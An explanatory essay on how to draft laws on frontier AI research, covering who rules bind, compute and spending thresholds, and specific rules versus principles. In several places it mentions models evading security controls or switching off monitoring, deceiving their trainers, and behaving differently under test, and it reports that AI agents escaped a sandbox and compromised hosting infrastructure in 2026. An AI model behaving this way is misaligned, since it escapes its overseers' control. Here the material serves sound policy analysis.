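# How to write laws on AI research: who must do what, and how to tell whether risk falls

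## What are the parts of a legal rule on AI research?

Laws on AI research govern how companies build artificial intelligence, rather than how people use it. Few exist so far. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision-making software, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Two statutes from that year, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, cover what a company does with a model before any customer sees it. Both bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced bills that would go much further and limit the research itself.

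### How a frontier model is made

Researchers begin work on a new model by testing ideas about design and data on small models, where a mistake costs little. Staff then collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other material, and start the main training run, called pre-training. This run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. During the run, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

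Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of fragments of training text, so a model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments uses about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Several laws and bills set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what they care about. How good a proxy it is matters mostly for deciding whom a rule should bind.

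Developers next refine the raw model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers, a stage called post-training. They alternate between refining and testing until the results satisfy them. Some tests measure usefulness, and others measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. The company can then let only its own staff and systems use the model, or release it by selling access or publishing the weights. Developers continue to update the model after release.

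By any definition, experiments, training and testing count as research and development, and selling access to customers does not. Internal use is harder to classify, because engineers may have the model draft a sales report or design its own successor, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a working system available only inside the organisation that built it, and distinguishes this from development, when the system does not yet do a job. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

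It is also getting harder to draw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard stages of development, testing and operation for the sake of compatibility with existing rules, while conceding that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, blur them. California's SB 27, one of the December 2026 bills, sorts by activity instead. Its category of frontier AI research and development takes in training, experiments and the running of AI agents, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). (They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.)

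### Why lawmakers look before release

Product law mostly applies once a product reaches the market, but by then a company may have been using a frontier model internally for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The internal version may also be riskier. Kwon and Casper describe companies running "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and giving internal systems permissions that no customer's chatbot gets, such as changing experimental code or starting training runs. Regulators see little of this, since internal use produces no customer complaints or press coverage.

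Much of the internal work is now AI research. Developers increasingly use their models to automate it, with limited outside oversight, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026, Kwon and Casper quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's model Claude "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". On many accounts, this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and people have less and less part in it. If a rule applied only at release, inspectors would see only the latest model in such a chain, long after the choices that shaped it were made.

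The other worry is theft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, pointed out that someone could steal a model before its developer releases it. Its evidence was the general history of computer crime, and it had no example of a stolen frontier model. Its nearest case was LLaMa, whose weights leaked after a limited release, appearing on public websites within a week of Meta offering researchers access in February 2023. The argument for securing models during development therefore rests more on how valuable the models are than on past thefts.

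There is a real case against early intervention. Anderljung and colleagues themselves acknowledge that premature rules may lock in a poor understanding of the technology and may burden safety research along with other research. Curl and Rozenshtein add that lawmakers must predict a harm to prevent it, but can learn from it if they respond afterwards. They favour prevention where harm comes fast or cannot be undone. Whether to regulate AI research itself therefore seems to depend mainly on whether its mistakes can be corrected. There is little reason to do so if they can, but a strong reason if even one is likely to be permanent.

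### Turning a wish into a rule

A complete rule has six parts. The duty-holder is the person or organisation that must comply, and the trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force. The required conduct is what the duty-holder must do or refrain from doing. Proof of compliance is the record, test or inspection that shows whether it did. The fifth part is the consequence of a breach. The sixth is the risk path, the chain of causes by which the conduct should make a harm less likely or less severe. A tax code or a fire regulation has the first five parts, but the risk path is often not written down.

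A legal rule on AI research first needs to state who must follow it. "AI research shall be conducted safely" names nobody. If an accident happened in a rented data centre where a start-up was adapting a larger company's model, an inspector could not tell whether the duty fell on the data centre's owner, the start-up or the company that trained the model. SB 27, by contrast, applies only to a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months and has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Curl and Rozenshtein treat it as a core principle that a rule is likely to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

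A rule also needs a trigger, which specifies when the duty applies. Without one, a company can't tell whether the duty covers, say, an intern's ten-minute experiment. The trigger might be the moment before the company first uses, in its own research, any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Vague words in a trigger leave its coverage open to dispute. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both address internal use, but their coverage depends on terms such as "extensively" that neither statute defines. "Deploy" causes a similar problem. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found that in most cases the word could be read to cover more than public release, which leaves a company's lawyers free to argue for the narrower reading.

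A rule that requires a company to do AI research "safely" is hard to apply, because two honest engineers can disagree about whether an experiment was safe, and a judge has no good way to choose between them except by asking whether anything went wrong. The rule has to name specific acts instead. For example, it could say that the company must run the security tests in a list attached to the law, and must not let the model start training runs until the model passes them. How detailed these requirements should be is a separate question.

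A court could now decide the case if it had the evidence, but the company holds that evidence. So the rule must also require the company to keep its test results and a log of what the model did, and to let inspectors see both. Enacted laws require little of this. Under SB 53, developers hand over summaries of their risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no provision for independent verification in either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 27 would not bring in outside checks of developers' reports until 1 October 2028, eighteen months after its main limits begin.

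A legal rule also needs a remedy for when an inspector proves a breach. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings. Amendments had cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, a $1 million penalty is a thousandth of that budget, so the worked rule sets a daily penalty and adds a court order to stop.

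What could a court still not decide? Say the model never starts a training run itself, but writes the code for one, and an employee launches it unread. The words alone leave that open. A statement of the risk path helps: the aim is to keep a model that evades security controls from shaping its successors unnoticed, and an unread launch defeats the aim. A judge may still prefer the literal words, particularly where penalties are heavy, but now has something to reason from. The whole rule would run:

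> A company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months must run the security tests in the attached list on any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP before first using that model in its own AI research. The company must not let the model start training runs until the model passes. It must keep the test results, and a log of every training run the model starts, for five years, and must show them to the regulator's inspectors on request. At the Attorney General's request, a court may impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of breach and order the company to stop using the model. The purpose of this section is to prevent a model that evades security controls from shaping later models before people detect the fault.

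This rule is complete, but that doesn't make it good. Because the risk path is written out, a critic can look for its weak links. The rule depends on the tests catching the behaviour, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that models can behave differently in testing and in real use. A company that keeps adjusting a model internally will also soon be running something it never tested. SB 27 addresses this by restarting its own waiting period whenever the model's weights change. It does less to address a company that does the same research with a model just under the threshold, and this gap is one of Lifland and colleagues' two main objections to the bill as introduced. Even if every link holds, someone still has to estimate how much risk the rule removes.

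### Four forms of required conduct

Proposals differ most in the conduct they require, and lawmakers often combine several forms in one bill.

Reporting duties require a developer to tell the state or the public what it is doing. Under SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

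Approval regulation forbids an activity until a public body permits it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring approval for training a model, releasing its weights and opening access to it over the internet. Most such regimes require approval before a product goes on the market, as with medicines, but Anderljung and colleagues note that in the United States even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it.

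Standards with verification set out good practice and have an outside party check that the company follows it. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who endorses California's AB 1, writes in *RTFB* that the bill, introduced on 7 December 2026, would toughen SB 53 and add "embedded evaluators", assessors who work inside the developer.

Direct limits and bans restrict the research itself. SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that a developer may spend on frontier research, and would make it wait before using a new model to speed up that research. The bill as introduced leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank, so neither limit can be applied yet. Other legislators want a complete halt. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the California package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. On 29 September, Stan's *'Civilizational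 extinction risk'* (2026) reported that US Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban such systems until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties.

### Who can enforce it

The same conduct can have very different legal status. For example, Amodei has described a waiting period as one of Anthropic's voluntary steps. If the company dropped it, no regulator could go to court to restore it, although a company that falsely told the public it was still waiting might face a deception claim.

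An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the officials below them. A president could direct federal agencies to buy AI only from companies that wait, and officials who ignored the order would be held accountable. The order could not require a private company to wait unless the Constitution or an existing statute gave the president the power to require it. Either way, the next president could revoke the order.

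An agency rule binds companies, and the agency that issued it can usually investigate and penalise them. But the agency has only the authority that a legislature gave it, and a company can ask a court to strike down a rule that exceeds that authority. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before federal agencies could run an approval system for AI.

A legislature passes a statute, which specifies who can enforce it. Under SB 27 only the attorney general could sue, while some other statutes let injured people sue. Different legal instruments also work together. SB 27 would let the Office of Emergency Services set further numerical limits on the pace of AI progress from July 2027. In Europe, signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign use it to meet binding duties under the AI Act.

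A federal statute can override a state one. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override would last for three years after enactment. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's bills appeared in December 2026.

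## Who should the rule bind?

A frontier model depends on many businesses besides the one that trains it, and lawmakers could put a duty on any of them. Curl and Rozenshtein sort these actors into seven roles: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. One company can play several roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and sells a chatbot. A duty therefore works better when attached to a role than to a type of company.

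### From chip to user

Chip makers control an input to AI research that nobody can copy. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and ASML supplies all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. A government would therefore have very few firms to watch. But a chip maker doesn't normally see what a buyer does with a chip. A ban on sales to certain buyers would restrict their medical research as much as their weapons work, and it wouldn't prevent a reckless experiment by an approved buyer.

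Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, already meter each customer's usage and can cut a customer off at once. A provider could notice an enormous training run, but to judge whether the run was safe, it would need to look at methods that the customer treats as trade secrets. A duty on cloud providers would also miss developers that own their data centres. President Biden's 2023 executive order tried to close that gap by requiring owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

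Data suppliers can help protect privacy and copyright by keeping private or pirated material out of training sets, but they can probably do little about a model that evades its developer's security controls.

Model developers design the experiments, hold the weights and decide which systems a model may access. A duty on developers does not cover what other people do with a model after release.

Deployers build products on top of models, and end users decide what to ask the models to do. When a company keeps a model to itself, the developer fills both roles, so duties written for outside deployers and customers would not cover its research. Enabling platforms, such as Amazon and TaskRabbit, are a partial exception because people and models can use them to carry out digital plans in the physical world. A research model that escaped and tried to buy chemicals or hire a courier would probably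 have to use one.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, tends to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of an AI system that gives false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions was cheapest.

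Research inside a company is an easier case, and the main duty should fall on the developer. If an unreleased model starts switching off monitoring software, the developer can withdraw the model's permissions the same day, while the chip maker can at most refuse the developer's next order.

The principle only identifies who can prevent a harm, though, and the developer also has the most to gain from continuing. This is a reason to place a smaller duty on someone else as well. For instance, if cloud providers had to report who was running very large computing jobs, the state would not depend entirely on what the developer tells it.

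### Regulating uses

Once lawmakers decide to bind developers, they must still decide what brings a developer under the rule. Some people would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "AI safety is not a model property", because whether an output does harm depends on its context. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar case against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, and wanted lawmakers to regulate applications instead. On this view, a medical regulator already knows how to recognize a dangerous diagnosis, and developers stay free to experiment.

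Regulating the uses of AI may not be the lighter option. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could affect someone's access to jobs or services. Because the bill defined "decision" so broadly, a firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm.

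Use-based rules work poorly for research that never becomes a product. They can sometimes apply: Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a use-based rule could cover a developer who trades on financial markets with an unreleased model. But if a model learns during training to deceive the people training it, the fault exists before anyone uses the model. A lawmaker could list AI research as a regulated use, which is roughly what SB 27's waiting period does, but that would still not cover the training run that produced the model.

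### Regulating models, and the veto of SB 1047

Supporters of model-based rules want to put the burden on the few companies that build the most capable systems, so that everyone else can use those systems freely. They also point out that a flaw in a base model carries over into the products other companies build on it.

SB 1047, the most prominent American attempt, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages from developers who failed to meet these duties.

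Much of the debate was about the threshold. Critics said that as computing got cheaper, a fixed number would cover more and more ordinary models, so an amendment added a second condition, $100 million in computing costs. Other critics objected that no research tied 10^26 FLOP to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that most supporters conceded this but defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

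Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Events partly supported his view. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power on each question after training. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that only a few models seemed to exceed 10^26 FLOP and that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

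Still, the governor's objection was an odd reason to reject the whole bill. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is a lower threshold, which would bind more companies. Newsom then convened a working group, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles without backing any bill. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach". The duty changed far more than the threshold, and a crude threshold is presumably easier to accept when companies that cross it have to file some paperwork than when they risk having to pay damages.

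Model-based rules cover unreleased research better than use-based ones because a threshold can apply as soon as training starts. But they don't cover research done in small experiments, and compute is harder to count than it seems. A law has to specify whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data.

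Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a successor that stays under the threshold. The successor might be more capable than the covered model. This could become routine in a company that has automated much of its research.

### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves propose entity-based regulation, in which a fact about the company triggers the rules. They argue that AI development is much more like banking than drug making. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole.

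Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company's duties can address risks that a rule about the properties of models would not cover, such as a foreign government stealing an algorithm that makes training far cheaper, or a badly vetted employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

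This is the best of the three approaches for research that never becomes a product, because it covers a company from the day the company spends the money, whatever it builds and even if it sells nothing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one under $1 billion. They reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law have long had ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would stand out. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They concede that they have no very good answer, but maintain that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

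A third difficulty, which gets less attention in the paper, is that entity-based triggers require lawmakers to define research, even though they avoid the need to define a model. The sample clause defines the research it counts partly by whether it aims to produce models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Accountants would have to decide which salaries and experiments served that aim.

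### What the laws count

The three American statutes share most of their definitions almost word for word. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It is a "frontier model" if its training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

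A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to do so. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner.

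New York eventually adopted the same definitions. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training frontier models (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). In January, the New York State Senate (2026) printed a replacement text that used California's figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

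Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The engrossed bill, the version the first chamber passed, has the same two thresholds.

The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models whatever their revenue. It defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. Providers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

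| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $100 million in computing costs for the model |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (New York) | Replaced in March 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $100 million in computing costs, per model and in total |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
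| RAISE Act, amended (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None |
| SB 27 (California) | Bill, introduced 7 December 2026 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Research spending above $1 billion in twelve months |
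| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Proposal | None | Research spending above $1 billion a year, past or planned |

Most of SB 53's duties depend on the model, although its revenue test makes it look like a company-based law. A large developer must publish a safety framework for its frontier models, but the framework does not have to cover experiments on smaller models, even at the largest company. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, but the statute lists no similar requirement for algorithms.

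The definition of "deploy" also matters, because a developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model. SB 53 defines deploying as giving a third party access, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, adds "researching" to that exception. By contrast, New York's 2025 text counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. New York's amended Act drops this and covers internal use through separate duties, as California does.

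Illinois comes closest to a trigger that applies to research itself. Under the engrossed bill, from 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its identity, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The state would know who is developing these models, but the filing would not describe the work.

### One company, four answers

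Suppose a company has $300 million in revenue and spends $1.4 billion a year on frontier research. Its largest model has 750 billion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The usual rule of thumb, six FLOP per weight per token, puts the training compute at 6 × 750 billion × 20 trillion, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

SB 53 doesn't apply, because the model was trained with just under 10^26 operations. The New York and Illinois laws won't apply either when they take effect. SB 27 would apply, since the company meets both of its criteria. If the company offers the model in Europe, the EU AI Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk.

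Now suppose the staff train the same model further, with another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.05 × 10^26, and the company becomes a frontier developer in California. If it had planned this from the start, it would have been a frontier developer when training began, because the definition includes computing power that a developer "intends to use". It must now publish a basic report when it releases the model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. It doesn't have to produce a safety framework or regular summaries of the risks from internal use until after a calendar year in which revenue passes $500 million.

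Some duties in SB 53, including the ones that reach furthest into research, apply only to companies that have large revenues or whose affiliates do. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how much risky research the company does. A company that sold nothing and lived on investors' money could spend ten times as much on research as a company these duties cover, and they would never apply to it unless its affiliates had large revenues.

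Revenue is easy to check. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does well on all three criteria. A developer can plan its training compute in advance, but outsiders mostly have to estimate it. Research spending is the closest measure to what a rule on research is meant to cover, but it is probably the hardest of the three measures to verify, since a company decides for itself which costs to call frontier research. SB 27's pairing of spending with compute seems a reasonable compromise, despite the gap just below its compute threshold.

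### Universities, start-ups and research exemptions

SB 53's definitions do not exempt universities. Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, so in practice only the compute threshold excludes them. New York's 2025 text exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engaged in academic research. The amended Act keeps an academic exemption and extends it to Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

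Start-ups are exempt because they are small. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need more legislation.

The EU AI Act's exemptions are much wider. They apply to activities instead of institutions, so a company can rely on them as easily as a university can. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market.

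These exclusions have limits. A developer that plans to sell a model can't claim that science is its sole purpose, and the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system, so a lawyer could argue that some in-house systems are covered. Still, there is a strong case that the Act doesn't cover a frontier model that a company keeps for its own experiments. The exclusions make sense in a law about products, but a law on AI research that copied them would exempt most of what it was meant to govern.

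### People who modify someone else's model

Suppose a start-up downloads a model whose original training took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adapts it with a thousandth as much computation. Under California's law, the adapted model is a frontier model because the original training counts towards its total. But the start-up isn't a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. New York's amended Act works the same way. Illinois's engrossed bill refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which leaves a little more room to argue that it covers someone who modifies an existing model.

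Another way to build on a stronger model is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs and gets similar abilities for much less computing power. New York's 2025 text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed that provision. As a result, a distilled model now counts only if it passes 10^26 FLOP by itself.

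Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Few modifiers will reach that threshold. The start-up, for example, would have needed almost 7 × 10^25 FLOP, several hundred times what it used.

Removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing power, so someone who does that to a downloaded model will normally have no duties under any of these laws. The original developer may not know about the change. In her memo on signing the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul accepts that a developer may have limited knowledge of an incident it reports if an unaffiliated party has modified the model. The developer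 can prevent this kind of harm easily only before it publishes the weights.

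## How precisely should the required conduct be written?

A law can set a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, or it can tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. With the limit, drivers know in advance that 68 is legal, and a camera can catch anyone doing 80. But 70 is too fast in fog, and only the vaguer instruction covers that. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a choice in drafting duties for AI developers. A specific rule requires or forbids a particular act, while a principle states an aim, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and leaves the company to work out how to meet it.

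Specific rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce. They also go out of date, and they encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Principles last longer and allow for better methods, but an inspector has to judge each case, and companies may find those judgments arbitrary. A statute can mix the two, for instance by setting an exact deadline for incident reports while requiring only "adequate" testing.

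### Two questions for each duty

One of the two questions Schuett and colleagues ask about each duty is how specific it should be at most. A duty can be more specific if people understand the risk well and know what conduct reduces it. It may also need to be more specific if legal certainty matters a lot, or if companies' interests diverge from the public's.

Lawmakers must also decide whether the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards should supply the detail. The choice depends on who has the expertise and information, whose interests match the law's aim, and how quickly each body can revise what it has written. It also depends on whether the body that delegates the work can oversee the one that does it.

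They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed before its 2023 AI summit. They conclude that reporting duties should be quite specific, because regulators already know roughly what information to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Security rules should be moderately specific, because attacks particular to AI are poorly understood but national security agencies know a lot about spies and thieves. For flaws reported by outsiders, the answer depends on the kind of flaw. Rules for ordinary bugs can be specific, because they can copy the methods software companies already use. Rules for flaws in the model itself should be less specific, because it is often unclear how to repair them and publicising them could do harm.

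Requirements to test for dangerous abilities should stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards. The main difficulty is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities with tools, better prompts or extra training. The best techniques differ between models, and a model's developers usually know which ones work on it. A fixed protocol could therefore miss an ability that a determined user would find. Schuett and colleagues would also word the duty to have a safety framework abstractly, because experts disagree about which precautions suit which abilities.

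This advice gives the vaguest wording to some of the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk, so it comes with conditions. Regulators and outside parties should watch closely how companies apply the principles, perhaps with officials working permanently in developers' offices, and governments should urgently hire people who can do this. Rules should then become more specific as good practice emerges. American nuclear regulation instead moved from detailed requirements to broader ones, after the detailed ones had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island. But nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out knowing more than the industry.

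SB 53 follows only part of this advice. It lets large developers decide much of what goes into their safety frameworks but does not require independent verification.

### Do the seven assumptions still hold?

In July 2024, Schuett and colleagues set out seven assumptions behind the advice to begin with principles. They write that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

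They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened both assumptions. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures in the weeks before 24 August. If these organisations can't reliably contain an agent, a legislature is unlikely to know the right method well enough to write it into a statute. But an accident does make one kind of specific rule easier to write, because once investigators know how the agents got out, lawmakers can ban the setup that allowed it.

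A third assumption is that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them full access to models. The British institute's place on that list supports this slightly, since it is a government body with specialist staff and had similar trouble. This evidence is weak because the list doesn't show how often each organisation's containment held.

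The fourth assumption is that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Schuett and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether this favours principles or specific rules, since a company might abuse the freedom a principle gives it or game a specific rule. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes whole development pipelines organised around benchmarks, standardised tests and safety audits, as developers try to outcompete each other. If this is right, the assumption still holds, and naming a particular test in a law has become riskier, because developers will optimise for that test.

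Two more assumptions concern regulators. The first is that they have limited expertise and information. SB 53's reporting duties now give California some information, so this assumption is slightly weaker than it was. The second is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. American law has barely tested this assumption, and it seems the weakest of the seven. To judge whether a developer tried hard enough to elicit dangerous abilities, an inspector needs much of the knowledge needed to design the tests.

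Finally, they assume that developers can cope with legal uncertainty because there are only a handful of them and they are worth billions. That is still true of the companies SB 27 would bind, but it becomes less true as companies with smaller budgets build capable models, since a small company can't employ a team of lawyers to interpret the word "acceptable".

The case for starting with principles is about as strong as it was in 2024, but the close oversight that was supposed to come with them is mostly missing.

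### Actions, results and plans

A drafter also has to choose which stage of a company's work the duty applies to. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes planning, acting and output. A process-based duty requires the company to analyse its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and usually to carry out the plan. An action-based duty prescribes a step or a piece of equipment. A result-based duty sets an outcome and lets the company choose how to reach it.

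Which type of duty works depends largely on what the regulator can observe. For an action-based duty, the regulator must know beforehand which action reduces the harm, and then only has to check whether the company took it. This suits industries where companies work in similar ways with stable technology. For a result-based duty, the regulator doesn't need to know how to prevent the harm, but it must be able to measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost. When neither is possible, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for process-based duties, though the regulator must then be able to tell a serious plan from an empty one.

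| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are costly to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies are alike and technology is stable | Action-based or result-based | Action-based |
| Companies differ or technology keeps changing | Result-based | Process-based |

Meat inspection shows why a regulator might switch to requiring companies to plan their own controls. American inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method called "poke and sniff", which rarely detects microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to find the points in their own production where they could control contamination. A plant must set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when it exceeds the limit. Inspectors can read the plant's plan and records, and can take their own samples.

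Some process-based laws require only a plan. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans to use less of them, but doesn't make them follow the plans. That can still work when planning reveals ways to save money, such as wasting less solvent so the factory can buy less. But an AI developer that looks for hazards may find a reason to delay a profitable model, so it probably needs a legal duty to act on what it finds.

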